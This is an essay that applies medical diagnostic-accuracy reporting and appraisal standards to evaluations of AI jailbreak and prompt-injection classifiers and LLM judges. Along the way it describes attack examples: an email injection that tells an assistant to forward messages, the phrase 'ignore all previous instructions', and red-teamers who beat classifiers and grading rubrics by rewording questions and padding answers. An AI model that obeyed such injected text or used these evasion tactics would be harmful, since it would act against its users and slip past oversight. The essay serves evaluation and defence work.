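# What clinical diagnostic-accuracy standards would require of AI safety classifier evaluations

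## How medical tests are evaluated and how safety classifiers are

A safety classifier, which developers also call a guardrail, is a model that labels an AI system's inputs, outputs or whole exchanges as allowed or not allowed. Most guard against two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker plants in data the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user or operator. Classifier makers usually sum up quality as a detection rate, the share of attacks that the classifier flags.

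Medical researchers have used the same quantity for much longer and call it sensitivity. In a diagnostic accuracy study, they run a test on a group of people, use a better method to find out who has the disease, and count how often the two results agree. Such studies have often reported accuracy figures that the tests did not match in ordinary clinics, and since 2003 methodologists have written standards based on those failures.

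*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines the few terms that the standards share. The index test is the test being evaluated. For a safety classifier, this is one version at one threshold, the score above which it flags an input. The target condition is what the test should detect, here a defined kind of attack or harmful exchange. The reference standard is the best available method for deciding who has the condition. For classifiers, this is the labelling procedure, which may make errors whether it uses human reviewers, another model or a rule.

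### Where the classifier sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts them by when they act. An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, so a blocked attack uses little computation. An output filter checks the response and usually has to wait for it. Other methods act between these two points, using the model's activations or gradients while it processes the prompt, and typically need access to the model's internals.

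Filters against prompt injection often sit at a different point in the system. An AI agent calls tools (email search, a calendar, a web browser) and adds whatever they return to its working context. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small detector screens every tool output. The system either drops a flagged output or stops and asks a human, so a false alarm keeps the agent from completing the user's task.

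An output filter that receives only the response can miss harmful content that is recognizable only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who had the model answer in riddles and metaphors, so that a chemical procedure read like a fairy tale without the original prompt. The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt that produced it. Because this takes more compute, they also built cascades, in which a smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to one that uses more compute. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier.

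A system with several layers has more than one detection rate. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a defence with an input filter and an output filter, has an input miss rate and an output detection rate, and the output rate covers only the prompts that the input filter missed. AutoDefense, an output-only system in the same comparison, has the highest output detection rate, but its rate covers every response. Clinicians describe this problem in terms of a test's role. Bossuyt and colleagues distinguish triage, add-on and replacement tests, and readers need to know which kind a test is to interpret its sensitivity.

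### The two-by-two table

All the usual accuracy measures come from four counts. In an invented example, an email assistant receives 1,000 messages, 100 of which contain a prompt injection. Its filter flags 80 of the messages with injections and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

| | Attack | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

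The attack column gives a detection rate of 80/100, or 80%. The benign column gives a false positive rate (the share of benign inputs flagged) of 45/900, or 5%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which is 95% here.

The rows give the predictive values. Of the 125 flagged messages, 80 were attacks, so the positive predictive value is 64%, which is the chance that a person who opens a flagged message will find an injection. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged messages that are harmless, is 855/875, or 97.7%. The flag rate, the share of all messages flagged, is 12.5% and can be computed without true labels.

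Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of inputs that are truly attacks. With prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*,

positive predictive value = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, *p* is 10%. If the same filter were used, with the same two error rates, on a mailbox where one message in a thousand is an attack, it would flag 80 attacks and 4,995 harmless messages out of 100,000. Its positive predictive value would drop from 64% to 1.6%.

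The diagnostic odds ratio summarizes the table in one number. The odds of a flag are 80 to 20, or 4, among attacks and 45 to 855, or about 0.053, among benign messages. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 76. The ratio does not depend on prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing studies. But it can hide differences that matter a great deal to anyone running an email assistant. This filter detects 80% of attacks and flags 5% of benign messages, and a filter that detects 95% and flags 20% would have the same odds ratio.

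*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that most evaluations of prompt-injection detectors give one aggregate score, typically F1, on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the positive predictive value, so it also depends on prevalence. The invented filter has an F1 of 0.71 on the table above. On a test set of 500 attacks and 500 benign messages, with the same error rates, it would have an F1 of 0.86. F1 can also hide a high error rate on one class. One detector that Shire and Kim tested scored above 0.98 on the held-out split but flagged about a third of a set of benign prompts on security-related topics.

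### One gate or several

So far the 1,000 messages have simply been there. How an evaluator gathers them matters at least as much as the arithmetic.

A single-gate design selects one sample using one set of admission criteria, before anyone knows the true labels. A hospital might enrol every patient who arrives with chest pain in March, run the new test on all of them, and then establish who had a heart attack. A multi-gate design recruits known cases and known non-cases separately, such as confirmed heart-attack patients from a ward and healthy volunteers through an advertisement.

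Rutjes and colleagues introduced the labels "single-gate" and "two-gate" because "case-control" was causing confusion, but the new terms have not fully resolved it. In *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance*, Olsen, Zhelev and colleagues (2019) found 53 different design labels across 17 sets of guidance and evidence reports from NICE, the body that advises the English health service. One evidence report used "single-gate" for studies that recruited only patients with the target condition, which is hard to reconcile with the term's original meaning.

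Published classifier evaluations are nearly always multi-gate, though the term rarely appears in them. Shire and Kim took their injections from three public attack datasets and added machine-written variants. Their benign prompts came mainly from four public collections of ordinary instructions and conversations, which they had a language model paraphrase. They accepted the sources' labels. Attacks make up 53% of the test split. Wang and colleagues did much the same for jailbreaks, with attack prompts from four collections and "normal prompts" from two others, 805 from one and 1,000 from the other.

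Such a design can estimate both column rates, each from its own group. It cannot directly estimate the predictive values because the evaluator chose the ratio of cases to non-cases, as Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*. The 53% in the injection test split reflects how its makers assembled it. Liu expects a detector that screens every tool output to process far more benign outputs than injected ones.

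The column rates, sensitivity and specificity, can also be wrong. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* gives the standard reason, which is that cases and controls gathered separately may be more extreme than the people a clinic sees, making accuracy look too high. Bossuyt and colleagues write that these rates "are not fixed test properties" and that they vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. Similarly, a jailbreak classifier placed behind another filter receives only the inputs that filter let through, as a hospital specialist sees only the patients a family doctor could not diagnose.

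Hyde and colleagues report that the field does not recommend multi-gate designs as the main evaluation of a test, except at the very first stage. They still used one in a study of hearing screening at school entry, because the condition was so rare. *The diagnostic accuracy of the hand-held Raman spectrometer*, a study of a device for checking malaria drugs, also used one because the available collection held too few falsified drugs. AI developers can reasonably give the same reason. If one exchange in 100,000 is a jailbreak, a random sample of traffic will contain almost none.

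Medicine has a partial solution. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* shows that researchers can sample cases and controls from one well-defined group of known size and still get valid estimates, including predictive values, because they know what fraction of each they kept. In the mailbox with 100,000 messages, an evaluator could keep all 100 attacks and a random 1% of the benign messages, count about 50 false alarms, multiply that count by 100, and recover the positive predictive value of 1.6%.

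The nested design suits AI classifiers less well than it seems to. It saves money on the index test, because researchers need its result only for the people they keep, but they must already know who in the whole group has the disease. With AI, by contrast, labelling a million messages costs far more than scoring them. Classifier evaluations can still sample from one defined stream at a known rate, as the nested design does.

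### What a report must state: STARD 2015 and STARD-AI

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) first appeared in 2003 in two dozen journals, and the 2015 revision has 30 items arranged in the order of a scientific article. Authors should state whether they planned data collection before or after the tests took place (item 5), where and when they found participants (item 8), and whether these formed a consecutive, random or convenience series (item 9). They should also define the cut-off for a positive result, state whether they fixed it in advance (item 12a), and state whether the people applying the reference standard could see the index test's result (item 13b). The results section should contain a flow diagram of participants, the spread of severity among those with the condition, the alternative diagnoses among those without it, the two-by-two table, and a measure of precision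 such as a confidence interval.

Most of this applies to safety classifiers with only a change of terms. A public jailbreak dataset is a convenience series. Alternative diagnoses correspond to benign inputs that resemble attacks, such as a security lecturer's question about how injection attacks work.

STARD-AI, the version for tests built on artificial intelligence, followed on 15 September 2025. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, consulted more than 240 people in several rounds and ended with 18 new or modified items. The full list runs to 40 numbers, some of them split into parts. The 14 new entries, condensed here from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, are these:

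| Item | What authors report |
|---|---|
| 6 | Ethics committee approval, or why the study did not need it |
| 11 | Source of the data: routine collection, collection for this study, or an open repository |
| 12 | Who annotated the data, with what experience, and how |
| 13 | Devices that captured the data; software, with version, behind the index test |
| 14 | How the data were acquired and pre-processed, in replicable detail |
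| 15b | How the test was developed: training, validation, testing and external evaluation, with sample sizes |
| 15d | The intended end user and the expertise that user needs |
| 23 | Any analysis of errors, algorithmic bias and fairness |
| 28 | Whether the data match the distribution of the condition in the intended-use population |
| 29 | How an external dataset differs from the training, validation and test sets |
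| 35 | Ethical considerations and fairness in using the test |
| 39 | Commercial interests |
| 40a | Availability of data and code, and any restrictions |
| 40b | Whether outputs are stored and open to audit |

The four modified items are 1 (identify the study as a study of an AI test), 3 (explain how the test fits into a workflow), 7 (give eligibility criteria for the data as well as for the participants) and 25 (describe the training, validation and test sets).

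The additions focus on the provenance of the data (items 11 to 14) and its partitioning (items 15b, 25 and 29). Provenance covers where the examples came from, who labelled them and how they were processed. A developer who followed item 15b would state which attack collections were used for training, which were used to choose between versions, and which were held back for the final test.

That information is often hard to get from outside. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing commercial detectors of AI-written text, maps its plan to STARD-AI and notes at item 15b that the vendors do not disclose how they developed their products. The investigators froze and recorded the product versions instead, which is about the best an outsider can do. The protocol is a useful precedent because it applies STARD-AI to text rather than patients. However, it treats the items on severity and alternative diagnoses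 as inapplicable. That would be a mistake for safety classifiers, where the equivalents are the difficulty of the attacks and the kind of benign input, because both affect the results.

A reporting standard does not guarantee that studies will follow it. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations showing that studies reported an average of 1.4 more items after the 2003 STARD statement. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of emergency ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

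### Whether to believe the number: QUADAS-3

A study can be fully reported and still be badly designed. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* warns against using STARD to judge the quality of a study's design and refers readers to an appraisal tool instead. In an evaluation of fifteen injection detectors, Liu chose each detector's threshold on the same benign inputs used to evaluate it, and wrote that this favours the detectors. Liu reported the choice fully, but it still biases the detection rates upward.

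Systematic reviewers use an appraisal tool called QUADAS, which also dates from 2003. *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) organised it into four domains: patient selection, index test, reference standard, and flow and timing. In *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, February 2026), the domains are participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers rate each domain for risk of bias, meaning error built into how the study produced its number. They also rate the first three for applicability, meaning whether the study addressed the reader's question.

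For a safety classifier, the participants are the inputs, so the participants domain covers problems such as a test set whose attacks are easier than those in real traffic. The index test domain covers the classifier itself and how the evaluator ran it. The target condition domain covers how attacks are defined and labelled, including cases where reviewers check only what the classifier flagged. The analysis domain covers which inputs were included in the final table. A very small sample is a separate weakness, since it makes an estimate imprecise without necessarily biasing it.

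The most useful change for AI is that reviewers now judge each estimate separately instead of giving a whole study one verdict. In Liu's paper, at a 1% false positive rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark called BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, so the BIPIA figure is affected by overlap between training and test material. Liu did not find such overlap for the AgentDojo figure, so a single grade for the paper would be meaningless.

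The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, lists six phases. Reviewers state their question and define an ideal test accuracy trial once per review. For each study, they draw a flow diagram and choose which estimates to assess. They then rate each estimate by domain and overall. In *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, a review of a test for brain infections, one high-risk domain was enough to make the overall risk of bias high, and missing information ruled out a low rating, even if the evaluation had been done properly. QUADAS-AI, a version for AI tests, was still in development according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, a July 2026 review.

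Reviewers describe an ideal trial, the study they would run if money and practicality were no object, then compare each real study with it. In an ideal trial of an injection filter on an email agent, the evaluator might fix the classifier's version and threshold, then take every tool output that the deployed agent receives over, say, a month, or a random sample of them. The filter scores each output without blocking any, so that its verdicts cannot change what happens next. Trained reviewers who cannot see the scores label every sampled output by a written definition of an injection. The evaluator enters every sampled output in the two-by-two table, including those that were too long for the filter or that the reviewers found ambiguous, under rules fixed beforehand. If one output in 10,000 carries an injection, the evaluator needs about a million labels to collect 100 attacks.

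Developers shouldn't be expected to run that trial, but they can do parts of it. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on the right inputs, Anthropic's production traffic, in shadow mode, meaning that it scored exchanges without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of them. The exchanges had no true labels, so the result is only a flag rate. It does limit the false positive rate to about 5 in 10,000 benign exchanges, even if every flag was a mistake. It doesn't set a minimum for the detection rate, because a program that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would have produced the same figure.

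## Defining the attack and deciding the true label

In the ideal trial of an injection filter, trained reviewers label every input using a written definition of an attack. Real evaluations often reuse labels from public datasets, as Shire and Kim did, but the creators of those datasets did not all mean the same thing by "attack". An evaluator has to decide what counts as an attack, and then who or what will judge whether each input is one.

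### Four things people call an attack

Asking a chatbot to write a phishing email is a harmful request, and most chat models refuse it. If the person wraps the request in a story about two fictional hackers to get past the refusal, it becomes a jailbreak attempt, which succeeds if the model writes the email. A prompt injection doesn't need to contain a harmful request. A user might reasonably ask an AI assistant to "forward the last ten messages to this address", but the same sentence is an injection if a stranger plants it in an email for the assistant to read.

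A labeller can recognise a harmful request from the prompt alone, but whether the attack succeeds depends on the response, and therefore on the model that gave it. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of jailbreak attacks, defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt *P* for which JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True, where *G* is the harmful goal. Some prompts that meet this definition no longer do so when the model or the judge changes.

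Attempted attacks can far outnumber successful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the predecessor of the Anthropic system discussed above, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a random sample of the prompts that outside testers had written against their classifiers on a model with no safety training. Only about 16% extracted enough detail to count as successes. They think this is probably because rewording the questions to get past the classifiers had changed what the testers were asking for. A classifier that blocked only the successful prompts would therefore miss most of the attempts but none of the successes.

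Classifiers built for one of these conditions often do badly on the others. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran several published classifiers on a collection of public datasets, grouped by type of attack. LlamaGuard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, detected 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Two detectors built for prompt injection, from the companies Protect AI and Deepset, failed in other ways:

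| Share flagged | LlamaGuard | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Prompt injections planted in data | 27.4% | 8.0% | >99.9% |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 15.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Benign inputs | 3.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% |

Deepset v2 appears to cover everything, but it also flags 82.4% of benign inputs.

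With differences this large, a single detection rate for a mixed test set depends mostly on the proportion of each attack type. At the rates in the table, ProtectAI v2 would detect 67% of a set with nine jailbreaks for every planted injection, but 15% if the proportions were reversed. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Prompt Guard 2 as a detector of both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so anyone who evaluates it should report a rate for each.

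Medical reviewers face the same mismatch. *Developing a framework for assessing the applicability of the target condition*, published in November 2025, examines 50 systematic reviews whose authors had serious doubts that a study's reference standard matched their question. Its framework lists four sources of concern. A study may cover different sub-categories of the condition, set a different threshold for having it, fail to apply the reference standard to everyone, or misclassify people. In seven of the 50 reviews, the doubts came from misunderstanding the appraisal tool's question, so judging applicability is apparently difficult even for people who do it regularly.

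LlamaGuard's two figures are based on different sub-categories. Similarly, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates (the share of attacks that get through) are between unlike things or rely on measurements with low validity.

### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *GuardNet*. On 50 items that a language model wrote for the study, a mix of benign prompts, injections and jailbreaks, the detector ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000. On the 200 items of JBB-Behaviors, the JailbreakBench dataset, its F1 was 0.000. It flagged none of the 100 harmful items and 1% of the benign ones. Neves and colleagues interpret these results as memorisation, meaning that the detector had learned public attacks and could not generalise to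 attacks published after its release.

A simpler explanation is that JBB-Behaviors does not contain jailbreaks or injections. Its 100 harmful entries are plain requests, such as one for a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their passwords, and each has a benign counterpart on the same topic. JailbreakBench keeps its attack prompts in a separate repository. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The detector's two labels are injection and benign, so benign is the correct label for a plain request for a phishing email.

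Fomin's results help separate the two readings. If the problem were memorisation, the detector should do better on harmful requests that were public before its release in 2024, such as those in AdvBench, a 2023 collection. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.0% of the requests in AdvBench and a later collection, HarmBench, but 73.6% of the jailbreaks. JBB-Behaviors was also partly older material, since Chao and colleagues took 18 of its harmful requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Protect AI also reports that the detector caught 99.74% of the injections among 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on, which would be hard to achieve by memorisation alone.

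The fall to zero looks mostly like the result of a change of target condition. Running the detector on the same 100 requests twice, once plain and once wrapped in JailbreakBench's attack prompts, would test this directly. Memorisation may still explain part of the perfect score, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the model that wrote their 50 items may have reproduced well-known attacks. The 8.0% on planted injections is a poor result for an injection detector, whatever the reason.

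The zero is also odd because Neves and colleagues describe the F1 figures in this comparison as the best each model reached across a range of thresholds. A detector that flagged all 200 items would have an F1 of 0.667, so a model's best F1 could not be 0.000 if the range included a threshold low enough to flag everything. On the same items, their own system, GuardNet, reached an F1 of 0.714, not far above 0.667, while flagging 53% of the benign requests.

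### Messages, exchanges, sessions and attackers

Evaluators also have to choose a unit of analysis, which can be a single message, an exchange, a whole session, or an attacker. Radiologists have the same choice when a scan may show several tumours, and sensitivity per tumour can differ a lot from sensitivity per patient.

If a filter catches 90% of attack messages and its errors are independent across messages, someone who sends ten will get at least one past it 65% of the time. If the operator only needs to notice the attacker once, the same filter almost never fails, because the chance of it missing all ten messages is one in ten billion. False alarms also add up. At a false positive rate of 1% per message, about 40% of harmless 50-message sessions would contain at least one flag. In practice, one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so the errors will not be independent, and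 evaluators should measure the session rate directly.

Anthropic's testing used an unusually large unit of attack, the universal jailbreak, which is one prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for one. Participants had ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and submitted 113 reports on how many they had got the guarded model to answer. In none of the reports had a participant succeeded on all ten.

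The same data are less reassuring when counted by question. Jailbreaks met the lower of two bars for success on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in four. Sharma and colleagues also pooled each person's reports, since a real attacker could combine several jailbreaks, and found that the best participant had met the higher bar on six of the ten questions. These results are all correct, but the one in the abstract is about universal jailbreaks. A reader who wants to know how often the system gives a single dangerous answer needs the figures by question.

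### Grading answers against a rubric

Whether a response "answered" a question is a matter of degree, so Sharma and colleagues used a rubric. They put each forbidden question to a model without safety training and collected its answers. A language model used these answers to list the key points that a real answer tends to contain. Another model graded each tester's response by counting how many of these points it contained. The team classified the response as a jailbreak if it scored at least half the average score of the first model's answers.

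In a hypothetical case, a rubric has 12 items and the unguarded model's answers contain 8 of them on average. A response with 4 items, only a third of the list, then counts as a jailbreak. Under the higher bar, which required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, a response would need about 8 items.

The low bar is a cautious choice for the claim Anthropic wanted to make. It makes an attack easier to count as a success, so "nobody answered all ten" is a stronger finding at half the detail than at full detail. But the same paper uses a different definition for a second set of experiments. There, a response had to cover at least 25% of the topics in the unguarded answers and at least two distinct harmful topics, and it also had to pass separate checks that it was not a refusal and that it answered the original question. Some responses would be jailbreaks by one definition and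 failures by the other, which is the "different level" problem from the medical framework.

The rubric was also easier to beat than the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers mainly reworded harmful questions to look innocent or got the model to write very long answers, which picked up points through volume. The team believes that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's, and lists as a limitation that the grading had trouble telling ordinary knowledge from information someone could act on. The reference standard therefore made errors in both directions. Still, a rubric lets readers see what earned the points, unlike a bare verdict of "harmful".

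### LLM judges against human labels

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so jailbreak studies often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a response and labels it harmful or harmless. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with human labels. Three experts labelled 200 pairs of jailbreak prompts and responses and agreed about 95% of the time. Their majority vote became the true label. The team then added 100 benign examples that resemble harmful ones.

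| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Harmful items missed | Harmless items called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (matches set phrases) | 56.0% | 9.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 12.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 60.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 5.5% | 11.6% |

Agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much would happen by chance. The rates in the table imply that about 110 of the 300 items were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have agreed with the experts 63% of the time, more often than the rule-based judge did. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 prompt collections, notes that JailbreakBench was released without a kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure of agreement, for its human labellers.

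*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. Labellers saw the original request and the response, and scored the response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The study then compared four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

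The HarmBench classifier, which was right 78.3% of the time in the table above, was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of the time on another's. On the first model's responses, a judge called JailJudge had an area under the ROC curve of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. This area is the probability that the judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

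I don't think the near-chance result applies to LLM judges in general. Human reviewers saw only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already called harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the harmless responses that StrongREJECT had misclassified. A judge can perform near chance on that subset and still do well across all of a model's responses.

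The study does support a narrower criticism of StrongREJECT, that about 78% of its alarms in this sample were false. By the study's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the lowest harm scores were the most common, which fits the counts.) False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, tries a request up to 10,000 times, and evaluators usually count the request as broken if the judge flags any response as harmful. Even if the model never complied, a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses would flag at least one response within 100 attempts 99.4% of the time, assuming its errors were independent. In one comparison in the paper, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false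 alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Human labels based on different criteria are not interchangeable either. The labellers in this study rated whether the model was willing to comply, so instructions that would never work still counted as harmful. Under Anthropic's rubric, an answer with the wrong details would earn few points.

A judge's error rates also change with the material. In a human check in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard called many harmless answers unsafe. The other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, raised fewer false alarms but agreed less with people overall. In the JailbreakBench comparison, by contrast, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are worse at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than at spotting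 explicit violence. That study had no human labels and measured only consistency, so it can expose unreliable judges but not confirm that consistent ones are right.

The wording of a judge model's prompt can change its labels, so an evaluation that names the judge but not the prompt leaves out much of the reference standard. Fomin used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect planted injections with four prompts. Its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%.

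Evaluators should therefore check a judge against people on their own data, item by item. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labeled 164 of 300 responses safe and 136 unsafe, while GPT-4o labeled 150 safe and 150 unsafe. The paper describes the two as closely consistent, but those totals are compatible with agreement on anywhere from about 5% to 95% of individual responses. A two-by-two table of judge against human labels would have shown the actual agreement.

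### When the classifier helps to set the label

Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when the index test forms part of the reference standard, for instance when a panel deciding who has heart failure uses the result of the new blood test under study. In the extreme case, a classifier's own outputs are used as the true labels, so its measured detection rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero.

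Accidentally grading a test against its own results is easier with safety classifiers than with blood tests, because the same products serve as guardrails and as judges. Two of the six judges in the JailbreakBench comparison were versions of Llama Guard. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 as its main judge across 12 experimental conditions, and GPT-4o led to the same classification in only 8 of the 11 conditions available for comparison. Using Llama Guard 3 as the judge is reasonable in a paper that isn't evaluating Llama Guard, but reusing those labels to rank guardrails would give Llama Guard 3 a perfect score and would probably favour classifiers trained on similar data.

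Blinding labellers to the classifier's result (STARD item 13b) addresses part of the problem. Evaluators can hide the scores from human labellers and keep them out of an LLM judge's prompt. They can also shuffle flagged and unflagged inputs into one queue, since a reviewer given only flagged messages already knows what the classifier decided.

Blinding cannot stop two models from making the same mistake for the same reason. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that records its own decision on each request. Outside judges, who never saw the model's deliberation, agreed only moderately with each other, and the model's record correlated with their verdicts about as well. *ShallowDefend* treats this as support for using the record as a training signal, but shared blind spots between the model and the judges could also produce this result.

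There is direct evidence that judges' errors are not independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* took responses that all but one of its judges had labelled wrongly and checked how the remaining judge did. If the errors were independent, that judge should have kept its usual accuracy, a little above 50%. One judge was right on only 17% of these responses. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. Some of this may be because the responses were selected for having already fooled StrongREJECT.

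### What a judge's errors do to the detection rate

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the classifier's and the judge's errors are independent. Suppose 10% of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and the classifier actually detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other inputs. An LLM judge labels the inputs with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is reasonably good compared with the judges above.

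| | Judge says attack | Of these, flagged | Judge says benign | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 true attacks | 900 | 810 | 100 | 90 |
| 9,000 benign inputs | 450 | 4.5 | 8,550 | 85.5 |
| Total | 1,350 | 814.5 | 8,650 | 175.5 |

The apparent detection rate is 814.5/1,350, or about 60%, and the apparent false positive rate is 175.5/8,650, or 2%. A third of the inputs the judge labels as attacks are benign, so even a perfect classifier would appear to detect only 67% of attacks when measured against this judge.

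In general, for prevalence *p*, true detection rate *d*, true false positive rate *f*, judge sensitivity *s* and judge specificity *c*,

apparent detection rate = (*psd* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*f*) / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

With a perfect judge this reduces to *d*, but with an imperfect one it also depends on prevalence. The same classifier and judge would give an apparent detection rate of 85% on a test set that is half attacks, and 15% on a stream where attacks make up 1%. So a developer who moved from a balanced benchmark to realistic traffic could see the apparent rate fall sharply without any change in the classifier. At 10% prevalence, the error rates of Llama-3-70B, the most accurate judge in the JailbreakBench table, would make a true detection rate of 90% appear to be 43%. That figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, since a third of the JailbreakBench items were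 benign examples chosen to look harmful.

Shared errors raise the apparent detection rate. Suppose the judge is instead a close relative of the classifier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It misses 100 attacks, and the classifier misses 80 of the same ones. It wrongly labels 90 benign inputs as attacks, and the classifier flags 80 of those too. The judge now labels 990 inputs as attacks and the classifier flags 960 of them, so the apparent detection rate is 97%. The apparent false positive rate falls to 0.3%. Both figures are better than the classifier's true rates, even though this judge's own error rates are better than the previous judge's.

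If the errors are independent and the evaluator knows *s* and *c*, it is possible to work backwards. The share of all inputs that are attacks is

(share that the judge calls attacks − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* + *c* − 1),

and the share that are attacks and flagged is

(share flagged and called attacks − (1 − *c*) × share flagged) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

In the first example these come to (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10 and (0.08145 − 0.05 × 0.099)/0.85 = 0.09, and dividing the second by the first recovers the true detection rate of 90%. Applied to the judge that shares the classifier's errors, the same correction gives 107%, which is impossible, so the evaluator can at least see that something is wrong. With a smaller overlap in errors, the correction would give a believable figure that was still too high. To detect this, the evaluator would need blinded human labels, including some for inputs on which the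 classifier and the judge agree.

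## Choosing the attacks and the benign inputs

Even with perfect labels, a detection rate depends on which attacks the evaluator collected. An injection filter may catch every email that contains "ignore all previous instructions" but miss those that read like a colleague's reminder, so its detection rate depends on the proportion of each in the test set. Medical researchers use the term spectrum bias for the error that arises when the mix of easy and hard cases in a study differs from the mix in actual use.

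### A cancer test that worked on advanced cancer

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that often rises in the blood of people with bowel cancer. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, use it as their example of a test that proved less accurate than it first appeared. An early study found high levels in 35 of 36 people with known advanced bowel cancer, a sensitivity of 97%, and much lower levels in healthy people. Later studies included people with earlier-stage bowel cancer and people with other cancers or digestive disorders. Accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using CEA to diagnose or screen for bowel cancer.

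Results reported by stage show this fall in sensitivity. Carpelan-Holmström, Haglund and colleagues (1995), in *Preoperative serum levels of CEA and CA 242 in colorectal cancer*, measured CEA in 260 patients before surgery. Sensitivity was 26% at the earliest stage, then 32%, 38% and 77% at the most advanced. The overall figure of 43% is the average of those four, weighted by how many patients the hospital had at each stage. It is close to the 46% that *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic and Prognostic Serum Biomarkers* gives after pooling 42 studies.

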